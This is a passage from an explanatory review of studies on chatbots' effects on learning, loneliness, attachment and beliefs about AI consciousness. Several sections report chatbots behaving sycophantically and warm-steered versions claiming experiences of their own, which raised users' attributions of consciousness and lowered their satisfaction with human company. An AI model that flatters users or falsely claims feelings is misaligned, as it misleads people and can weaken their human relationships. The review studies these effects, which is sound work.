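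People can also learn from using a chatbot. In the Trio study, 12 of the chatbot users mainly had it write or fix their code, and their groups averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another 12 asked it to explain the code or the underlying ideas, and their groups averaged 65% or more. The two people who had the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood did best. Typing out the chatbot's code by hand brought no visible benefit over pasting it.

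Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with fractions. People who said they had mainly asked for hints solved 76% of the final problems, about the same as the comparison group, while those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%. Anthropic writes of the Trio study that how people used AI "influenced" how much they retained. That goes beyond the evidence, because people in both studies chose how to use the chatbot, and the more motivated ones may have chosen to ask for explanations. In the fractions experiment, people who had the chatbot but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, well above the comparison group, and the chatbot is very unlikely to have caused that difference.

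Better evidence comes from Bastani and colleagues' (2025) randomised trial with high-school students, which Liu and colleagues summarise. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. The harm was smaller with a version that guided them through the work as a tutor would, so a chatbot's design can make a difference, even if it does not remove the problem.

### Has anyone shown a lasting loss of ability?

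No study has yet shown that using a chatbot makes people lastingly worse at something they could already do. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin's study took about an hour and measured how well people learned a new skill, so it could not show whether they lost an existing one.

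There is some longer-term evidence that people learn less. In a randomised trial, Barcaui (2025) found lasting drops in performance among undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, using records from a mathematics tutoring program. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that a chatbot can easily solve, such as word problems. In supervised tests where they could not use AI, their odds of answering these problems correctly fell by 25% over eleven quarters, relative to problems less open to AI help. A student who once had a 70% chance of answering correctly would now have a chance of about 64%. In unsupervised work, students' results on word problems appeared to improve.

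This is consistent with students getting answers from chatbots, but nobody randomly assigned them to use one, so anything else that made word problems harder for recent students could have produced the same result. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%.

The closest evidence of people losing a skill they already had is a study, cited by Shaw and Nave, of doctors who examine the bowel for growths (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). It found signs that the doctors' unaided performance had declined after they became used to AI assistance. The study was observational, and the AI analysed images instead of holding conversations.

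*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Trials can measure what people learn, but not at the scale of current AI use. Companies' usage records cover that scale but show only what people accomplish with AI, not what they could do without it. A programmer's skills could decline for years without the records showing it if their output stayed high.

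## Do chatbots relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Studies of loneliness have run longer than most studies of thinking. Several trials lasted two to four weeks, and one survey ran for a year. People generally feel less lonely right after talking to a friendly chatbot. But in two trials that lasted weeks, people who chatted daily ended up no less lonely than people who wrote a diary or played word games. Heavy users are often lonelier than light users, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

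### Relief straight after a chat

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to Jessie, a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3 and was instructed to be creative and very talkative. Before and after the 15 minutes, participants rated statements such as "I feel left out", which gave a loneliness score on a 100-point scale.

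| How people spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to the chatbot, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell by about seven points among people who talked to a chatbot or to another person, and rose by five among people who did nothing. It also fell by three points among people who watched YouTube, but that could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that the chatbot did as well as a person, but groups of about 50 are too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The person was also a stranger from the same recruitment website, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a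 friend. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of one confusing question, although they report similar results with those people included.

A later experiment with 1,381 people compared three chatbots built on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, but did not change significantly with a bot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the difference. On a 100-point scale, people rated how heard they felt at 71 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. But this assistant had instructions to avoid personal interaction, unlike ChatGPT in ordinary use. The experiment therefore shows that warmth helps, but not whether companion apps relieve loneliness better than the general assistants most people use.

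Participants who rate their loneliness twice in 20 minutes might also guess what the researchers hope to find. In another experiment, the researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation. Those who had talked to the companion were still 11 points less lonely than those assigned the limited bot.

### Does the relief add up?

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in which 314 people talked to the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day and 362 others only reported how lonely they were. The chatbot users' average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. If that relief had lasted, they would have started each chat less lonely than the other group, and the gap would have grown during the week.

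The published estimates imply that the chatbot users' loneliness before each chat fell by about 1.35 points a day, no faster than the 1.42 points a day in the group without a chatbot. The users were also about as lonely before their chats as the other group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that both groups may have improved because a daily check-in felt caring. Each chat seems to have brought about six points of relief, most of which had gone by the next day. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the result as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

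Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested for a lasting effect at the University of British Columbia (UBC). They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. One group texted another new student, picked at random. Another texted "Sam", a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

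Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% each among those who texted a chatbot and those who kept a one-sentence journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with the chatbot, which took far more time than the journal but reduced loneliness no further.

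This result can be reconciled with the earlier experiments, because a person can feel better after every conversation and still be just as lonely two weeks later. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, so the chatbot improved their mood at the time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that De Freitas's team also found more relief with a companion than with journaling, but they measured it immediately.

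Sam's replies expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so they don't seem to be the problem. Li suggests that students lacked the chance to give support in return. They showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards another student, and feeling that you matter to someone may depend on giving support as well as receiving it.

A simpler explanation is that the students who texted a peer gained an acquaintance at their new university. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can suggest a study group or a coffee, which Sam could not. It is also unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, and forgetting them would have made it a worse companion. The trial shows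 that an introduction to another student helped more than this chatbot did. To test whether human messages themselves help, researchers would have to prevent the pairs from meeting and not tell participants whether they were texting a person or a chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 people who completed the trial, the two groups did not differ significantly after three weeks in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure that includes whether people feel they belong in their community. A trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so Replika could have had a small effect in either direction.

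Some participants nevertheless believed that Replika had helped them. The more humanlike they thought it was, the more they said it had improved their relationships with family and friends, and by day 21 this correlation was strong (0.71). But how humanlike they thought Replika was did not correlate significantly with their social health scores. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement, or people who see a chatbot as humanlike also credit it with improvements that did not happen.

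One longer study found a larger effect. People who used Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. The comparison group had access to counselling and health education events, which makes the result more impressive, but it is unclear whether the researchers assigned people to the chatbot at random.

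Trials with older adults are also inconclusive. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials with a total of 190 participants, though some of the trials may have used robots. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the result is compatible with either a very large benefit or serious harm.

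### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

In the largest of these trials, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked, which made nine conditions. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI and the rest at the MIT Media Lab.

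In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people using either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people using text, but that these advantages shrank with heavy use. They also reported that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. In a revised abstract, they report that no assigned condition had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

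The original findings were fragile because the differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and came from an analysis that adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot. That adjustment can bias the comparison because the assigned version affected how long people used it. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. At six minutes a day, the analysis therefore compares typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen typists. If keen users tend to be lonelier, this makes the voice look better than it is.

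Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample during the four weeks, and so did the time people spent with others. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Nobody in the trial went without a chatbot, as in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, so the trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

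In the result that remained after the revision, people who chose to use the chatbot more finished the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. Average use ranged from one to 28 minutes a day. The researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, so this result does not establish that more use caused more harm.

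Suppose two participants both start with an average loneliness score of 2.2. In the second week, one of them splits up with her boyfriend. She begins talking to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a night instead of five and finishes the trial at 2.8. The other has an uneventful month, keeps to five minutes and finishes at 2.2. Heavier use goes with greater loneliness here, even if the conversations comforted the first participant and she would have reached 3.0 without them. Adjusting for starting scores doesn't change this, because they were the same. The data would look the same if the chatbot had instead made her lonelier by keeping her at home.

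### A year of ordinary use

Folk and Dunn (2026), two of the researchers behind the UBC trial, tried to establish which comes first, loneliness or social use of chatbots. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Of the 2,149 people who took part, 979 completed all four surveys. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 26% to 30% of respondents in each survey said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for instance to have regular conversations or get advice on life decisions.

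The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, one of which was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt. By this measure, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and about the same size.

The other measure was a broader set of questions about social connection. Here too, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a significant fall in connection.

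In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that feelings of isolation come and go, while people's general sense of connection changes slowly, so she would not expect a chatbot to reshape it in a few months. Her explanation is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had not committed in advance to either measure, so a link that appears on only one of them needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Folk and Dunn also urge caution.

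They also asked about events that might cause both loneliness and chatbot use, such as moving house, a break-up, a new relationship or becoming a parent. None of these predicted later chatbot use, which makes them unlikely explanations. But the list could not include everything. Someone who becomes depressed or loses a job, for example, might also withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more. Folk avoids calling the pattern a "spiral" for this reason.

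### People with few friends

Average effects could hide harm to people who have nobody else to talk to. To examine this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats, for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Fewer than 12% said they used the service mainly for companionship, but about half described a chatbot as something like a friend or romantic partner. More than 80% of the donated chat sessions involved seeking emotional or social support, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

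Heavier chatbot use was associated with higher well-being overall, but with lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship. Heavy users with few friends or relatives to confide in also had lower well-being, especially if companionship was their main purpose. So did people who disclosed more sensitive things to a chatbot, although confiding in other people is usually associated with feeling better.

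The headline on Stanford's account goes beyond these results in two ways. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with a general questionnaire, so they did not show a change in loneliness. They also surveyed people only once, so they did not show that chatbot use makes people unhappy. Stanford's researchers suspect a vicious circle in which chatbot use further reduces contact with other people, but it is also possible that unhappy people with few friends confide in chatbots for comfort.

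Other surveys had the opposite result. Among older adults in Guangzhou, those who used AI for companionship were less lonely, and the difference was larger among those with fewer human ties (*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*). But users who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest people.

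These surveys differ in what they compare, as well as in respondents' age, country and choice of product. Everyone in the Character.AI survey already used the service, so Zhang and colleagues compared heavy users with light ones, and people seeking company with people seeking entertainment. A lonely pensioner who uses a chatbot may be better off than one who does not, even if the heaviest users of a companion app are worse off than casual ones. None of the surveys can show that the chatbot caused either difference.

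### Which comes first?

The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier. Folk and Dunn found the first effect on both of their measures, as one would expect when companies market chatbots as friends. This effect would link heavy use to loneliness even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

The trials also give some reason to doubt that modest use makes people lonelier. Students who texted Sam every day were no lonelier after two weeks than those who wrote in a journal, and three weeks of Replika did no detectable harm compared with word games. If a few minutes a day substantially increased loneliness, these trials should have shown some sign of it.

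These studies provide much less evidence about heavy use, because the researchers added only a short conversation to participants' otherwise unchanged lives. Folk is concerned about harm when people talk to AI "instead of a person" who would have been more rewarding. Such replacement could take hours a day over many months, but even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged under half an hour a day. Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the related possibility that agreeable chatbots make human company seem less satisfying.

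Guingrich and Graziano's trial offers an ambiguous hint about whether chatbots replace human company. After one and two weeks, people using Replika reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to than people playing word games. The chatbot does not seem to have satisfied their desire for company. It might have encouraged them to seek out others, or reminded them of what they lacked. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

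The most important gap in the evidence concerns severely lonely people. The students in the UBC trial rarely felt very isolated, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. A housebound person may have no peer to text, so the alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people felt lonelier after 15 minutes alone with their thoughts. For a housebound person, even an hour of relief might be worth having. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which a starving person should eat if there is nothing else. But she says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may also be more at risk of withdrawing further.

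A chatbot might do more to relieve loneliness by helping people talk to each other. In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, while the others used AI for an unrelated task. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

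## Do users become attached to chatbots, and what happens to their human relationships?

People can come to miss a chatbot even if it does nothing for their loneliness. In the most detailed trial so far, British adults who talked to a friendly chatbot for a month found it less appealing as the weeks passed, but grew sadder about the conversations ending. In another trial, Americans who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used a neutral one, though both groups spent the same amount of time with other people.

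### Setting warmth like a dose

Kirk and colleagues adjusted how friendly a chatbot was by changing the model's internal activity. Researchers usually make chatbots friendlier with written instructions, which users can persuade the chatbot to ignore. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and successive layers transform these numbers until the last layer predicts the next word. The researchers assembled nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding it, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's numbers at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.

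If h stands for the model's original numbers at that layer and v for the steering vector, the altered model uses h + λv, where λ is the dose. At 0 the model behaves normally. At 1 it is warm, jokes, expresses emotion and claims to have had experiences of its own, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Because the versions differ only in dose, the researchers could plot each outcome against it and detect a peak in the middle that a comparison of "warm" with "cold" would miss. In a preliminary study, 297 people's ratings of the model's warmth rose steadily with λ, and its replies stayed coherent.

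Steering also kept the model's manner more stable than instructions did. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, strongly steered versions shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points.

The vector also affected sycophancy: scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as λ increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects of the "warm" versions may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with users more, rather than from its friendliness.

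### Liking fades while attachment grows

Kirk and colleagues measured "liking" and "wanting" separately, because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. To measure liking, they asked people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot had been. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

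| Measure (0 to 100) | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | Lead of warm versions shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose 1.9 points a week overall, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell 1.7 points a week overall, faster with warm versions |
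| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Measured only at the start and end |

The warm versions lost their lead partly because people tired of them, but slightly more because people came to like the cold ones. People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. By then the question meant something different, and a paid daily routine was ending too. These changes could explain why sadness rose among users of every version, but not why people were sadder to leave the warm versions, because the researchers had assigned the versions at random.

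Kirk and colleagues point out that novelty also wears off in good marriages while attachment deepens, so fading excitement is not a bad sign in itself. They were more concerned that, over the month, people felt less understood by the chatbot yet became sadder to lose it.

Both liking and attachment peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were warmer. The median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28. They describe this as closest to the dose with the greatest impact, but it is almost midway between 0 and 0.5. The exact position of the peak is also uncertain because the study tested only five doses.

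For some kinds of attachment, the topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's warmth. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the chatbot than people who debated government policy, while scores for the warm and cold versions differed by 2.7 points. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed that it did.

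The trial also tested behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them leave at once or stay to say goodbye without extra pay. 44% stayed. Their odds of staying were twice those of the 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month or the single session, and those who sign up for a month of daily conversations may already be keener on chatbots. Within the month-long trial, where the groups were comparable, people who used warm versions were not significantly more likely to stay than people who used cold ones. The sadness ratings are therefore better evidence than the goodbyes that warmth causes attachment.

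### What "one extra person in 23" means

Averages could hide a group of people who keep wanting a chatbot they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues estimated how each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at losing it changed over the month, then sorted people into four profiles. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but became less sad to lose it. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder to lose it, a pattern the researchers call "decoupled dependency".

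The published figures imply that this pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people given a warm version of the chatbot and 21% of those given a cold one. The difference is about 4.3 percentage points, or one extra person showing the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The difference is larger, at one extra person in every 11, when people who discussed personal matters with a warm version are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

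The profile depends only on the direction of change, so it would include someone whose liking slipped from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12. It is not a clinical diagnosis, and it does not require that people lost control of their use or neglected anything because of it. The method also pulls each person's estimated trend towards the group average. Because average sadness was rising, this probably inflates the number of people whose sadness appears to rise. The evidence for the difference is also modest. The researchers tested only for an increase, which gave p = 0.025, and a test for a difference in either direction would give p = 0.05, the usual threshold.

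A summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes these results as "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the same institute, are more cautious, noting that people with severe addictions carry on despite harm to their health or livelihood. They also note that in most addictions a larger dose creates more dependence, whereas the warmest chatbot created less. They think it more likely that heavy use would crowd out healthier activities.

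Guingrich and Graziano found little sign that using Replika became a habit in their trial. Four weeks after it ended, 22% of the Replika group said they had continued their daily task, compared with 62% of the group that had played word games. They also describe a five-week study by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in which people who used a chatbot socially became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. People who choose to use a companion app may respond differently from people whom researchers pay to try one.

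### Better moods, but no better health

Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference between the warm and cold versions in users' emotional or social health. They measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and combined the answers into a score for emotional health and another for social health. For emotional health, the 95% interval runs from 0.05 SD worse to 0.05 SD better, so an important average effect is unlikely. Warm versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

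People who discussed personal matters finished the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. The difference is tiny, and the average person in the personal group would have scored better than about 48% of the political group. But if talking about one's troubles helped, one would expect the personal group to have scored better.

The personal conversations may not have done any harm, though. Compared with people who had a single session, those who discussed politics finished 0.09 SD better off, while those who discussed personal matters were about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had personal conversations could have spent the time on something more useful. Again, the researchers did not randomise the groups being compared. The interval given for the political group's gain, 0.08 to 0.25, is also not centred on 0.09, so there seems to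 be a misprint.

### Coming to believe that AI is conscious

At the end of the trial, participants rated how conscious AI assistants seem, and whether they really are conscious, self-aware and able to feel emotions, pleasure and pain. People who had used warm versions gave ratings 11 points higher for how conscious AI seems and 5 points higher for whether it really has these qualities, although most participants still did not think AI was truly conscious.

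Among people who had only one conversation, the warm versions had no detectable effect on the second set of ratings. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated conversations. But they questioned the single-conversation group a month after its conversation and the repeated-conversation group at the end of its last conversation, so the effect of one conversation may have faded. Fading could also explain why one conversation with a warm chatbot did not increase people's interest in AI companionship. Nobody has tested whether the beliefs formed over a month last for another month.

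The warm versions expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, and some people may have believed them. All five versions were the same underlying model, so people's beliefs differed because of its manner. We also don't know how seriously people meant their answers. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes believing that a chatbot is conscious from merely saying so, and a rating from 0 to 100 cannot separate the two.

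*AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) in which most Americans accepted some possibility that language models have conscious experience. People still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things.

### Do other people start to seem less satisfying?

Chatbots could also affect relationships by changing what people expect from each other. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 Americans, using versions of GPT-4o. They first asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want from someone close to them or from an AI. Participants wanted understanding and reassurance mainly from other people, but valued practical information roughly equally from both.

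In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot gave them more of the support they associated with people, such as understanding (0.54 SD more) and reassurance (0.73 SD more), but no more useful information. In the third study, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

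In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (d = 0.20). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did (d = −0.03). They were still more inclined to take a personal problem to friends and family than to the chatbot, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group.

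The researchers think people were comparing the chatbot with the people in their lives. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This is weaker evidence than the difference itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not how understood people felt. Someone having a bad month with their friends might report feeling both less understood and less satisfied. The researchers also tested another explanation, that a sycophantic chatbot turns users against the people they complain about. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more than one with a neutral chatbot did.

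The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The neutral chatbot was unusually reserved because a second model removed any validating language from its replies, and the researchers chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The reported difference in satisfaction is between users of two chatbots, so it does not show that users of the sycophantic one were less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot. The researchers had also registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, which makes replication more important.

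The two long trials had conflicting results on one point. In the American trial, people felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, but in the British trial they felt less understood. The American participants discussed only personal matters, used a different model and had fewer sessions, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

In the last study, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is a stronger preference for sycophancy than Conlon and Schwardmann found with economic decisions, perhaps because people want something different when they discuss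 a personal problem. People might choose differently after longer use, since warm chatbots in the British trial had their greatest advantage at the start and lost most of it within a month.

### Whom would people rather confide in?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whether talking to a chatbot changes whom people want to talk to next. In two of their experiments, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The analysis covered 944 people.

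People who had wanted to talk to an AI and got one rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI mostly gave ratings similar to those from people who talked to a human. An automated check found no difference in empathy between the AI's replies to the two groups, so people's expectations probably affected how they experienced the conversation. Many earlier studies found AI more empathetic than humans, and this result suggests that the advantage may depend on whether people wanted to talk to an AI.

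Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people more likely to choose it again. But about 68% of the people assigned to an AI already preferred one before the conversation, so their preference hardly changed. Among those assigned to a human, the preference for AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The before and after questions were worded slightly differently, but most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it better than they had feared. They rated strangers as much less judgemental after the conversation than before it.

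The longer part of the paper uses data from the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, so it reports a new outcome for the same participants. They chose whom they would talk to about personal issues and could pick more than one option.

| Assigned topic | Would choose a chatbot: start | Would choose a chatbot: end | Would choose a human: start | Would choose a human: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
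| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The differences between topics suggest that personal conversations, not just a month of using ChatGPT, changed people's preferences. But at the start, 32% of the personal group and 20% of the impersonal group were already willing to confide in a chatbot, a larger gap than random assignment would usually produce. The researchers adjusted for this gap, which may have arisen because people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot dropped out. Only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey remained in the analysis, and their preferences may have been easier to change.

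In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, a policy paper based on the same data, Shi and colleagues argue that this change could gradually weaken human relationships. In their account, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague, gets a kind reply and comes back the next time they are upset. As they confide in friends less, they get less practice at it and their friendships suffer. It is plausible that people start confiding in chatbots this way, since most emotional use takes place on general assistants, but the claim that their friendships then suffer lacks evidence. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would prefer, and the revised analysis of the same trial found that neither the topic nor the type of chatbot had a significant effect on how much time people spent with others.

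### Is attachment harmful in itself?

People become attached to pets and to characters in novels, and people don't usually consider this a disorder unless it takes over their lives. The same standard seems reasonable for chatbots. Someone can be sad when conversations end without being emotionally dependent. Even people who consider themselves dependent on AI may not be emotionally dependent on it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, the typical participant who felt dependent on AI gave the lowest possible rating to statements about difficulty controlling their use, damage to their relationships, and feeling "an unbearable emptiness" when a chatbot became distant. These participants may have meant that they relied on AI for work or study.

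Attachment can also accompany both good and bad outcomes. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues (2026, not the team behind the fractions experiments) in which people who were more attached to a chatbot reported higher well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. This was a single survey, so attachment may not have caused either outcome.

The strongest reason for concern is that a chatbot may replace something better. The trials offer some support for this, since participants' preferences shifted towards chatbots and their satisfaction with other people was slightly lower, with no detectable gain in health. But none of the trials showed that chatbots made people see less of each other. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial socialised slightly less over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the chatbot was not necessarily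 the cause. A few minutes a day for a month is also unlikely to replace a friendship. Someone with no one to confide in may have no such relationship to replace. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". The chatbot may have made this person's isolation more painful by drawing attention to it, but did not necessarily cause the isolation.

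Another reason is that a company controls the chatbot and can change or withdraw it at any time. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users mourned it as they would a person. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who wrote "I am in full grief mode today" and wished they had been able to say goodbye. These users chose to post in public, so they are not typical. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted tens of thousands of posts from the protest campaign and found that many concerned practical matters such as notice periods and the quality of the replacement. But for those who did grieve, the attachment became harmful when the company retired the model, even if it had been harmless until then. A developer could reduce this harm by giving users more warning, or by designing the chatbot to do less to encourage a relationship in the first place. The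 British trial suggests that users would lose little in the long run from the second option, since participants gradually came to like the cooler versions and found them just as helpful.

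## Can chatbots treat depression and anxiety?

The long trials of loneliness and attachment mostly recruited people who were not ill, and a month of chatbot conversations did little to improve their mental health. Chatbots help somewhat more when people have symptoms of depression. Across 38 trials, they reduced depression by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect, while results for anxiety were mixed. But most of those trials tested older programs with scripted replies, and the comparison group often got no help. When researchers compared a newer chatbot with a workbook containing the same exercises, people used the chatbot far more, but they didn't improve more than the workbook group.

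### Therapy chatbots and general assistants

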